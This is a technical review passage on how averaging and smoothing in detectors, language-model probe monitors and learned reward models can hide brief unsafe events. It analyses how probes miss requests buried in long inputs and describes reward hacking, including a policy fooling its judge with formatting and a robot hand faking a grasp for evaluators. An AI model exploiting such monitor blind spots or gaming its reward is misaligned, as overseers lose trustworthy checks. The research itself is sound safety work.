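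Li and Xiao still smooth the final scores when they test the detector. This is a common practice, which *Learning Prompt-Enhanced Context Features for Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) explains as a way to remove transient noise that does not fit the expected duration of an anomaly. A developer who averages scores over a window therefore has to decide in advance how long an event should last.

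### The window should match the event

The effect of a wrong decision is easy to calculate. An example run has 1,000 steps, and each step's score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A sharp event raises the score at one step by 6, while a faint event raises the scores at 20 neighbouring steps by 1 each.

The mean of the whole run reveals neither event. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.032, and the sharp event raises it by 0.006, which gives a z-score (the rise divided by the standard deviation of the noise) of 0.19. The faint event's z-score is 0.63. A 20-step moving average raises these scores to 1.3 for the sharp event and 4.5 for the faint one. The maximum reveals the sharp event but usually misses the faint one. Noise alone typically reaches about 3 to 4 somewhere in the run, so the sharp event's step near 6 stands out, but the highest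 of the faint event's 20 steps is usually only about 2.9.

For an event of height h that lasts d steps, the best-placed window of w steps gives

$$z = \frac{h \,\min(d, w)}{\sqrt{w}}$$

The z-score is largest when the window length w equals the event's duration d. A shorter window leaves out part of the event, and a longer one adds steps that contain only noise. A window four times too long or four times too short halves the z-score. Taking the maximum of the individual scores is equivalent to using a one-step window, so it is the best choice for one-step events but a poor one for long, faint events.

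The event could be at any position, so a monitor has to search them all, and noise has many chances to cross the threshold. To account for this, each rule's threshold in the next table is high enough that noise alone triggers the alarm in only one run in 20. A rule with a detection rate of 5% therefore triggers the alarm no more often when there is an event than when there is none.

| Pooling rule | Sharp event detected (6 for one step) | Faint event detected (1 for 20 steps) |
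|---|---|---|
| Mean of the run | 7% | 16% |
| Mean of the 20 highest scores | about 50% | about 15% |
| Maximum | 98% | 9% |
| Highest 20-step average | about 10% | about 85% |

The second rule, top-k pooling, is common in video detectors and resembles a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It doesn't account for whether the high scores are adjacent, so it misses the strongest sign of the faint event, a run of 20 slightly raised scores. *Learning Where and When* (2026) addresses this by choosing its top segments from a contiguous window, but only during training. At test time the detector scores each segment independently, so separate events can still show up separately, although nearby ones may merge.

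Averaging a fixed number of top scores, k, also assumes roughly how long an event lasts. *DANTE* (2026), a system for finding unusual signals in data from the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, averages the scores of the 68 most unusual patches in each 32-second stretch. If a glitch covers only ten patches, the other 58 are ordinary and lower the average. The paper acknowledges that averaging 68 patches biases the system towards extended signals and that the system has shown poor sensitivity to very short ones, such as glitches under 1.6 seconds.

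Averaging also relies on the noise being independent from step to step. Errors in real scores often persist, for example while a shadow crosses the camera's view. If errors have a correlation of 0.9 one step apart, 0.81 two steps apart, and so on, the faint event's z-score under the matched window falls from 4.5 to 1.3, because 20 scores with nearly the same error contain much less information than 20 independent ones.

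### Median filters remove short events completely

A median filter replaces each score with the median of the scores in a window around it, rather than their average. In a five-step window, an event of one or two steps never fills most of the window, so without noise it disappears. An event of three or more steps fills most of the window at each of its own steps and keeps its full height. More generally, a window of 2m + 1 steps removes events of up to m steps and preserves longer ones.

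A moving average over five steps reduces a one-step event of 6 to 1.2 and one of 600 to 120, so a catastrophic score can still trigger the alarm. A five-step median reduces a one-step event to the level of the surrounding noise, however high the event is. With the noise from the earlier example, the median-filtered score at a very high one-step event averages about 0.3, and the filtered noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

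A median filter is useful when a sensor occasionally returns a nonsensical value for one frame. It removes the bad value and keeps the start of a longer event sharp, whereas a moving average would blur it. But it is the wrong filter for a monitor that has to detect a single unsafe action, because no threshold can detect a spike that the filter has removed.

### Long inputs dilute the score of a language-model monitor

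Designers of language model monitors face the same choice of window. Many monitors use an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds very little computation. The probe typically scores every token, then combines the scores into one decision about the whole text.

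Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained the probes mostly on short inputs, because training on long ones was 22 times as expensive. They then tested them on inputs that combined a request with large amounts of code. The ordinary inputs in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how often each probe missed an attack in a long input and how often it raised a false alarm on a long ordinary one. The last column is a weighted error over all the test sets, short and long.

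| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| The same, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Highest 10-token weighted average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |

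The mean fails, as expected, because a request of 100 tokens among 900,000 carries only about 1/9,000 of the weight.

Attention weighting is supposed to prevent this because the probe learns during training to give relevant tokens more weight. But the weights have to add up to 1, so every additional token slightly reduces the weight of the others. Suppose the probe gives 100 relevant tokens half of the total weight in an input of 10,000 tokens. Each of them then has 99 times the weight of an ordinary token. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the same ratio leaves them with about 1% of the total. To keep half, each would need 9,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, and training only on short inputs does not reward such an extreme ratio.

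Kramár and colleagues solved this by replacing the weighted average with a maximum. In their MultiMax probe, each of several heads (separately learned scoring functions) takes its single highest token, and the probe adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_j \; v_h^\top y_j$$

Here y_j is the processed activation at token j and v_h is what head h has learned. Adding harmless tokens can't lower a maximum, so this probe missed almost no long attacks.

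More tokens can raise a maximum by chance, which probably explains the false alarms on long inputs. With independent normal noise, at least one token crosses a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations about 3% of the time in 10,000 tokens, but about 95% of the time in 900,000. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short inputs, and adding up 20 maxima makes the rise larger. They attribute the false alarms to the attention probe, but their published table shows none for the attention probe and many for some of the maxima.

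The probe they selected for further experiments computes attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest. A 10-token window is long enough to reduce the effect of one stray word, and the length of the rest of the input does not dilute its average. This design is close to the matched window in the two-event example. The attention probe in the third row of the table did slightly better still after training on long inputs, so weighted averaging does not always cause dilution. The choice between the two probes depends largely on training cost.

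### A language model can lose track of sentences without any pooling rule

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested dilution more directly. They asked language models to return the numbers of the harmful sentences in a numbered list. The sentences came from three datasets of social-media posts and comments, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic language. They fixed the number of harmful sentences at between 10 and 100 and added harmless ones to make lists of up to 200 sentences. They repeated each setting 128 times with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

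As the number of harmless sentences grew, both recall and precision fell in all three datasets. The fall in precision is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model flags 80% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones, however long the list is. If 10 of 20 sentences are harmful, it flags 8 harmful sentences and 1 harmless one, for a precision of 89%. If the list grows to 200 with the same 10 harmful sentences, it flags 19 harmless ones and precision drops to 30%. The fall in recall is better evidence of dilution, because adding harmless sentences would not change recall if the model classified each sentence on its own.

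The models still estimated the share of harmful sentences fairly well. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list lets a model estimate roughly how many sentences are harmful but doesn't provide enough evidence to identify which ones. A monitor that reports only a total could therefore look well calibrated even if it identified the wrong steps.

When the models judged sentences one at a time, they caught 70 to 98% of the harmful ones, but only 28 to 59% of the sentences they flagged were harmful. General-purpose models showed the same trade-off when they compared pairs of robot video frames instead of scoring a whole sequence. In the dilution experiment, though, harmful sentences always made up at least 5% of the list, a far larger share than one unsafe step in a long trajectory. Current models are also much more capable than the three tested.

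### Averages work well when the evidence is spread out

The comparison by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, came out in favour of averages. Their probes had to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on six other datasets with between 86 and 2,984 examples each. If s_t is the score of token t, the six pooling rules were:

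| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of all s_t |
| Maximum | highest s_t |
| Last token | s_t at the end of the text |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over 40 neighbouring tokens |
| Softmax | average weighted by exp(s_t / 5) |
| Attention | average with separately learned weights |

Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the rolling means came close to those three on one dataset of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been decisive, but that dataset has only 86 test examples. McKenzie and colleagues think the three averages did best because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens.

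The softmax rule can behave like a mean or a maximum, depending on the number it divides the scores by. In a run of 1,000 steps with one score of 6 and zeros elsewhere, dividing by 5 gives the high score 0.3% of the weight, which is close to the mean. Dividing by 0.5 gives it 99%, which is close to the maximum. With softmax pooling, the visibility of a brief event therefore depends on that divisor and on the scale of the scores.

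These results are consistent with those from Gemini because the detection tasks differ. McKenzie and colleagues used texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens and tried to detect a property of the whole conversation, which corresponds to the faint, extended event in the two-event example. The Gemini probes had to find a short request in an input hundreds of times as long.

High average performance also hides how hard detection is when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. They therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, with a model that uses more compute checking what the probes flag.

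### Requiring sustained evidence

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues for more smoothing, because a single alarming word often doesn't indicate harmful intent. Many of the terms that appear in requests for help with weapons are also used in legitimate biology and chemistry. A probe that relies on its highest-scoring tokens therefore raises false alarms in ordinary technical conversations, and adding more such conversations to the training data had not fixed this.

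Their probe first averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens at every position. During training it then takes the mean of the eight highest of these averages, so that several windows have to support a decision. They add a penalty on the variation between windows:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

Here z̄_t is the 16-token average that ends at token t, p_t is a weight that grows with z̄_t, and μ is the weighted mean. The penalty applies only to harmless conversations.

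At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected 35.55% more harmful conversations, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes that also work while the text is being written. The test conversations about dangerous materials averaged about 3,000 tokens, long enough for evidence to accumulate. On McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, where conversations averaged about 300 tokens, the method improved on the closest earlier method by only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points on the team's main measure, a version of AUC that emphasises low false-alarm rates.

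Under the published formula, however, the eight windows need not contain separate evidence. The windows start one token apart, so a single high-scoring token appears in 16 of them and can produce all of the top eight. The top-eight average then equals the single highest average. The probe's main protection against stray words is the 16-token window, which reduces a one-token spike to a sixteenth of its height. Taking the top eight had a modest separate effect. On chemistry conversations, it raised the main measure from 78.9% to 81.0% for Llama 3.1, and repeated runs varied by 1 to 3 points.

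The experiments with the variance penalty say more about where smoothing belongs. He and colleagues tried it with three pooling methods and three language models:

| Pooling method | Language model | No penalty | Harmless conversations only | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted average in a short window | Llama 3.1 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| | Qwen3 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| | Gemma 2 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 67.9 |
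| Softmax over 16-token averages | Llama 3.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| | Qwen3 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| | Gemma 2 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| Mean of the top eight | Llama 3.1 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 81.0 |
| | Qwen3 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| | Gemma 2 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 |

Smoothing only the harmless conversations gave the best result in all nine comparisons, while smoothing everything did worse than no penalty in five of them. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but the pattern is consistent and makes sense. A harmful conversation may contain two separate harmful passages with ordinary text in between, and a penalty on variation discourages the probe from scoring those passages differently from the text around them, as He et al. also explain. Li and Xiao's video detector penalises variation only in normal videos for the same reason, whereas the 2018 detector smoothed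 only the anomalous ones.

When the probe is in use, it smooths its scores again with a moving average that gives each new window a weight of 0.1. Together, the two averages reduce a spike on a single token to about 5% of its height. But one step of an agent's work usually spans many tokens. If a destructive command is 12 tokens long and all 12 score equally high, the smoothed score still reaches 52% of that height, seven tokens after the command ends. The smoothing can therefore remove a stray word and still leave a single unsafe action visible, although the warning might come too late for a monitor that has to block the command before it runs.

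## What a policy does with a weakened penalty: reward-hacking cases

A monitor that smooths away a warning fails to report an event that would have happened anyway. A reward model that smooths away a penalty during training can make the event more common, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well. Researchers call the result reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines it for a single change of policy, from π to π′:

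$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two reward functions hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under one function and a lower one under the other. Here, the two functions are the reward used in training and the reward the developer intended. A smoothness prior can therefore shrink a penalty in the training reward without causing reward hacking, as long as unsafe policies still rank below safe ones.

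### A shortcut that needs the unsafe step

Suppose the agent in the 100-step example can choose between a safe route and a shortcut. The shortcut earns 3 more before any penalty, but it includes the unsafe step. With the correct penalty of −10, the shortcut's return is 7 below the safe route's, so the policy learns to take the safe route.

Smoothing the rewards with the squared-difference penalty at λ = 10 leaves −1.6 on the unsafe step and moves the other −8.4 to the surrounding steps. If safe routes pass through the same surrounding states, the −8.4 lowers the returns of both routes equally and doesn't affect the choice. A policy that switches to the shortcut then gains about 1.4 in learned return but loses 7 in true return, which is reward hacking by the definition above.

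The penalties along the shortcut still add up to −10, but preserving the sum is not enough. The penalty has to fall on states that only the unsafe route visits. If the steps immediately before and after the unsafe one are also unique to the shortcut, together they add another −2.3, and the shortcut's return is 0.8 lower than the safe route's.

A reward model trained on comparisons can fail in the same way while its accuracy looks good. In the earlier example with a single labelled pair, the smoothness penalty left a gap of 2.8 between the unsafe step and ordinary steps, and the model preferred the safe run with 94% probability. A policy would still gain 0.2 by taking an unsafe shortcut worth 3.

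Many shortcuts cause harm only some of the time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed hand-written rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars. One of the checks it proposes is to find the level of risk at which the risky and safe choices have equal expected reward, and to compare that level with the risk people would accept. The same check works for learned rewards. If the shortcut causes harm with probability p, and the penalty applies only when harm occurs, the policy takes the shortcut whenever p is below 3 divided by the remaining depth. The table assumes that safe routes share all the surrounding states.

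| Smoothing strength λ | Score left on the unsafe step | Shortcut's advantage if harm is certain | Risk of harm the policy accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −7.0 | below 30% |
| 1 | −4.5 | −1.5 | below 67% |
| 10 | −1.6 | +1.4 | any |
| 100 | −0.5 | +2.5 | any |

The two routes reverse order at λ ≈ 2.5. At λ = 1, the policy accepts more than twice the risk it should, but it still rejects a shortcut that is certain to cause harm, so a developer who tests only that case would find nothing wrong.

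A policy can also escape an unsmoothed penalty. If the reward is the change in a progress score, a robot that drops a cup and immediately recovers it might lose 0.4 and then gain 0.4. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) rewrites the discounted sum of these changes and finds that the agent in effect maximises the progress it accumulates over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 0.4 fall in the score that lasts one step reduces the return by at most 0.004. Even if the progress model detected every fall, the policy would have almost no incentive to avoid those it could quickly reverse.

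### CriticHack: a failure that grows along with success

A reward model needs to be more reliable for training a policy than for other uses. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They argue that errors average out when a developer uses scores to choose among existing recordings, but that a policy in training searches for high scores, so one rare region of wrong scores can make the reward unusable. They found that researchers have hardly begun to measure how far a policy can optimise against a learned robot reward before the score stops tracking the task.

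Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made one such measurement in *CRITICHACK*. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

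Luo and colleagues then trained this policy by reinforcement learning against several rewards, including Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of the run. They measured the results on 512 test runs per policy, using each drawer's exact position in the simulator. Each change in the table is uncertain by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
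|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The same training on the simulator's own measure hardly changed how often wrong-object failures occurred, so their rise comes from the learned rewards. Two common checks would have missed the problem. The first is whether success rises during training, and it did. The second is whether the reward model scores successes above failures, and Robometer did so in 85% of random pairs of a success and a failure. But most failures were runs in which the robot achieved little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

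Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Developers often add a penalty to keep the trained policy close to the initial one, and with a penalty of weight β on the KL divergence between them, the best policy produces each run τ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the initial policy and r the reward. Under weak optimisation (a large β), a kind of run becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over the runs it competes with. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 on the drawer task, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both. A reward model can rank successes above a particular failure and still make that failure more common.

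This rule needs only labelled runs of the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube lay there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks when a similar-looking decoy lay in the favoured position, and these stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places, or when training also included a blue decoy that Robometer could more easily tell from the target. In both cases wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

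The rule held in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues had predicted the outcome before training. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although it covers only two tasks. The formula also predicts what happens under strong optimisation, when only the highest scores matter. In a simpler set-up, training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the robot. One training run against Robometer in this set-up raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

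The effect carried over to a physical robot arm, with 120 trials per condition and no further training. The rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% for the policies trained against Robometer in simulation, and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure. The size of the gap between the two trained groups is uncertain, ranging from about 4 to 25 points, but all three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy in the other group.

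Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward for training in simulation. After each run, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-object failures stayed close to their original level. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help. On the physical robot, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

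Wrong-object failures are sustained, since the wrong drawer is usually still open and in full view of the camera at the end of the run. CriticHack therefore shows how a policy exploits behaviour that a reward model fails to penalise, but it does not show the effects of smoothing. Robometer gave each run a single score at the end, so there were no neighbouring step rewards to smooth. It detected that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the drawer the instruction meant. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that had opened the middle one. The two outcomes may lie close together in its internal representation, in which case latent smoothness would contribute to the error, but nobody has measured this. For a one-step accident, Robometer's eight-frame input would be a more basic problem, because in a 300-step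 run it would miss the moment of the accident about 97% of the time.

The formula does apply to the shortcut. Suppose 5% of the initial policy's runs take the shortcut, the rest take the safe route, and β = 1. The first row gives the result with the full penalty.

| Score left on the unsafe step | Extra reward for the shortcut | Share of runs with the unsafe step after training |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 3 | 0.005% |
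| −4.5 | 3 | 1.2% |
| −1.6 | 3 | 18% |
| −1.6 | 0 | 1.1% |

With β = 0.25, the 18% becomes 94%. In the second row, the policy still prefers the safe route after smoothing, but it takes the unsafe step about 250 times as often as it would with the full penalty. A weak penalty is dangerous when the penalized action brings some other benefit. In the last row, nothing rewards the unsafe step, so even the weakened penalty makes it rarer.

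### Three more cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object, using a reward model learned from human comparisons of video clips. The hand instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The people judging the clips saw the scene from a single angle and could not tell the difference. The developers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

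The hand could hold its position indefinitely, so the missing contact between hand and object was not a brief event. Smoothness is also an unlikely cause. The human evaluators favoured the false grasp, so a reward model that fitted their judgements perfectly would have made the same mistake at any smoothing strength.

A case from Christiano and colleagues does involve a brief event. They trained a reward model only on comparisons collected in advance, while the policy kept changing. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies became extremely long. Scoring a point takes only an instant, and the learned reward evidently underweighted it.

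The Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, though both events are equally brief. A smoothness prior that treats rises and drops alike cannot explain this difference. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the change in what the agent encounters as it improves. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so early clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of scoring. Their remedy was to keep collecting human judgements during training, which addresses the missing examples but does not change the smoothness of the model.

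In the third case, a reward signal gave too much weight to a brief feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its language models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of all mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style favoured training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" over those that didn't. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, partly because OpenAI reused some model outputs as training data.

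OpenAI does not describe how it computed this reward, but the reward responded too strongly to one or two words in a long answer. Smoothing would have reduced that response. If the spurious bonus had been smaller than the ordinary differences in quality between answers, training would have done little to reinforce those words. Errors like this give developers a good reason to distrust sharp changes in a reward.

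### When a spike is the error

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* turns this distrust into an algorithm with a proof. It considers an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states, which the paper calls corrupt. In general, no method can recover the true reward in this situation, but it becomes possible under three conditions:

- At least one state shows its true reward.
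- The true rewards R of any two states x and y differ by no more than the distance d(x, y) between them, which is a Lipschitz limit. The developer supplies the distance.
- Corrupt states stand out. Measured against the uncorrupted states, each of them breaks the limit more severely than any uncorrupted state does when measured against all states.

The algorithm sorts the states by how badly their observed rewards break the limit. It then goes down the list, marking each state as corrupt, until it reaches one that is consistent with all the states still unmarked. Finally, it replaces the reward of each corrupt state with the lowest value that the limit allows:

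$$\text{lb}(x) = \max_{y \,\in\, \text{uncorrupted}} \big(R(y) - d(x, y)\big)$$

Under the three conditions, the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states. If some optimal policy also avoids all of them, then any policy that is optimal under the corrected rewards is optimal under the true ones.

The paper tested this on a five-by-five grid. The true reward was 10 in the goal corner and fell to 6 in the most distant cells. Two other corners had a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. An ordinary agent went straight to one of these false corners and collected an average true reward of 48. An agent using the algorithm collected 64, the same as an agent given the true rewards, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes. It also reached 64 on a second grid, where false rewards blocked every optimal path, so the last condition may be stricter than necessary.

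A genuine one-step hazard breaks the second condition. Take a line of 100 states, one unit apart, with a true reward of −10 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. No reward is corrupt, but the unsafe state conflicts with the nine nearest states on each side, because the difference in reward exceeds the distance between them. Each of those 18 states conflicts only with the unsafe one, so the algorithm marks the unsafe state first, finds no conflict among the rest and stops. It then replaces −10 with −1, the lowest value the limit allows. This replacement, meant as a cautious estimate, removes nine tenths of the penalty, and a shortcut worth 3 through the unsafe state would now have a net gain of 2.

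This doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover such a reward. A developer could also satisfy the condition by setting the distance between the unsafe state and its neighbours to at least 10. But the developer would have to know in advance where the hazard is, and a false spike of up to the same size in that state would then go unnoticed.

The argument for removing spikes is much stronger when they point upwards. A policy returns to a false reward again and again, as it did in the grid and with the goblins, whereas a false penalty usually just makes it avoid something harmless. Removing a true penalty can cause the accident that the penalty was there to prevent. The algorithm treats all of these alike because it measures only the size of a difference, not its direction.

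### Smoothing the policy's parameters is different

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also associate reward hacking with sharp peaks, but they do not smooth the reward. They change how the policy trains, by maximising

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J is its expected learned reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term favours policies whose reward hardly changes when their parameters change slightly. The reward function itself stays the same, so a score of −10 on an unsafe step remains −10.

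In one experiment, a small language model was trained to solve grade-school mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Without regularisation, the policy learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The usual KL penalty raised accuracy to 55.5%, and gradient regularisation raised it to 67.8%. Gradient regularisation also did better than the KL penalty with reward models trained on preferences, for all three sizes of language model tested.

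Like the spike detector, the theory behind the method still assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, in this case across similar responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for reasoning tasks, where only one answer is correct. They also warn that their method could favour a peak that is flat but wrong, although they did not observe this. A reward model that has smoothed away most of a hazard's penalty could create such a peak. The shortcut would then have an advantage of 1.4 with no sharp change in reward around it, so gradient regularisation would do little to steer the policy away.

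## Designs that keep brief events visible

The shortcut raised the total reward because the developer added its benefit and its weakened penalty into one sum. A developer can instead keep the penalty out of the smoothed score, allow the score to change abruptly in certain places, or collect the missing labels, without which a flat score fits the data well.

### A separate limit on violations

One option is to smooth the task reward but learn a second function, the cost, without smoothing it. The policy then has to solve a constrained problem:

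$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here c is the cost of each step and d is the highest average cost per run that the developer accepts. A common training method maximises the reward minus η times the cost and raises η while the average cost exceeds d, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance. Suppose the unsafe step on the shortcut costs 1 and d is 0.01. Then η rises to about 3, where the penalty cancels the shortcut's extra reward, and the policy can take the shortcut in at most 1% of runs.

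The size of the cost still matters. If the learned cost of the unsafe step is 0.16 instead of 1, η rises to about 19 to compensate, but the same limit allows the shortcut in 6% of runs.

The simplest cost needs no learning. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that an engineer can list the unsafe states. They treat an accident as permanent, so an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. If an accident happens at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable, and the environment is deterministic, the optimal policy always chooses safe actions as long as

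$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C only has to exceed 0.106. Repeated forever, that small penalty is worth −10.6. The method turns a brief event into a lasting one, which smoothing would weaken far less. On simulated running tasks it caused far fewer accidents than several earlier methods, with comparable performance. But those accidents were falls and a robot's head touching the ground, which are easy to define. A torn napkin is not.

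Learning the cost from comparisons avoids the list, but again comparisons give little information about depth. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that the Bradley–Terry model learns the order of runs, whereas a limit on average cost depends on absolute values. One collision tends to lead to others, so true costs often have a long tail, which the learned costs underestimate. In three simulated navigation tasks with cost limits of 20, 35 and 40, policies trained on the learned costs ended at 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8.

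Their remedy uses an extra label for each run, safe or unsafe, and requires unsafe runs to exceed the threshold by a margin δ:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big)$$

With a margin of δ = 1, an unsafe run must have a predicted cost of 2 to reach the loss that a cost of 1 would give without the margin. The full method reduced the true costs to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5, all within the limits. A margin of 2 made the policy too cautious.

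Li and colleagues also add a term that rewards variation in predicted cost between runs, roughly a smoothness penalty with the sign reversed. On the task with a limit of 20, the average cost halfway through training was 24.8 without this term and 18.4 with a weight of 0.001. The final costs were almost equal, but the final return rose from 20.7 to 23.4. At a weight of 0.01, the final return fell to 6.5, so too much roughness also does harm.

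*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that such methods require developers to separate the task from safety beforehand, through a known task reward or separate kinds of labels. In practice, people's preferences often mix several objectives, and the paper's method learns from that mixture. The objection is reasonable, but developers may need to ask for little more than whether a run was acceptable.

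### Step credits that multiply

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns a cost from labels that record only whether a run has stayed acceptable so far. The labeller doesn't have to state a rule or identify the bad step. The method assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again.

A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run from step to step, gives each step a credit between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that no violation has happened by step t is the product of the credits so far:

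$$\hat P(\text{no violation by } t) = \prod_{k \le t} \hat P_k$$

A credit of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a credit of 0.01 reduces it to a hundredth. Training adjusts the credits until the products match the labels. The next table compares the product with the mean for three runs.

| Step credits | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 99 steps at 0.999, one at 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.989 |
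| 1,000 steps at 0.999 | 0.368 | 0.999 |

One bad step lowers the mean by 0.01 but brings the product close to zero. The product never rises again, so a monitor that checks it only at the end of a run would still detect the event. But a false alarm is just as permanent, and the last row shows that many slightly imperfect credits can make a long harmless run look doubtful. To keep the product above 0.9 over 1,000 ordinary steps, the credits have to average about 0.9999. Long runs with good labels push the credits toward that average.

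A product doesn't locate the bad step by itself, since a credit of 0.955 at each of 100 steps also multiplies to 0.01. As with rewards learned from comparisons, steps that also appear in safe runs help rule out this even spread. Low and colleagues also label each run at checkpoints, every 20 steps in most tasks. If a run is acceptable at step 40 but not at step 60, the violation lies between them. The loss has no smoothness term that would spread the violation over nearby steps.

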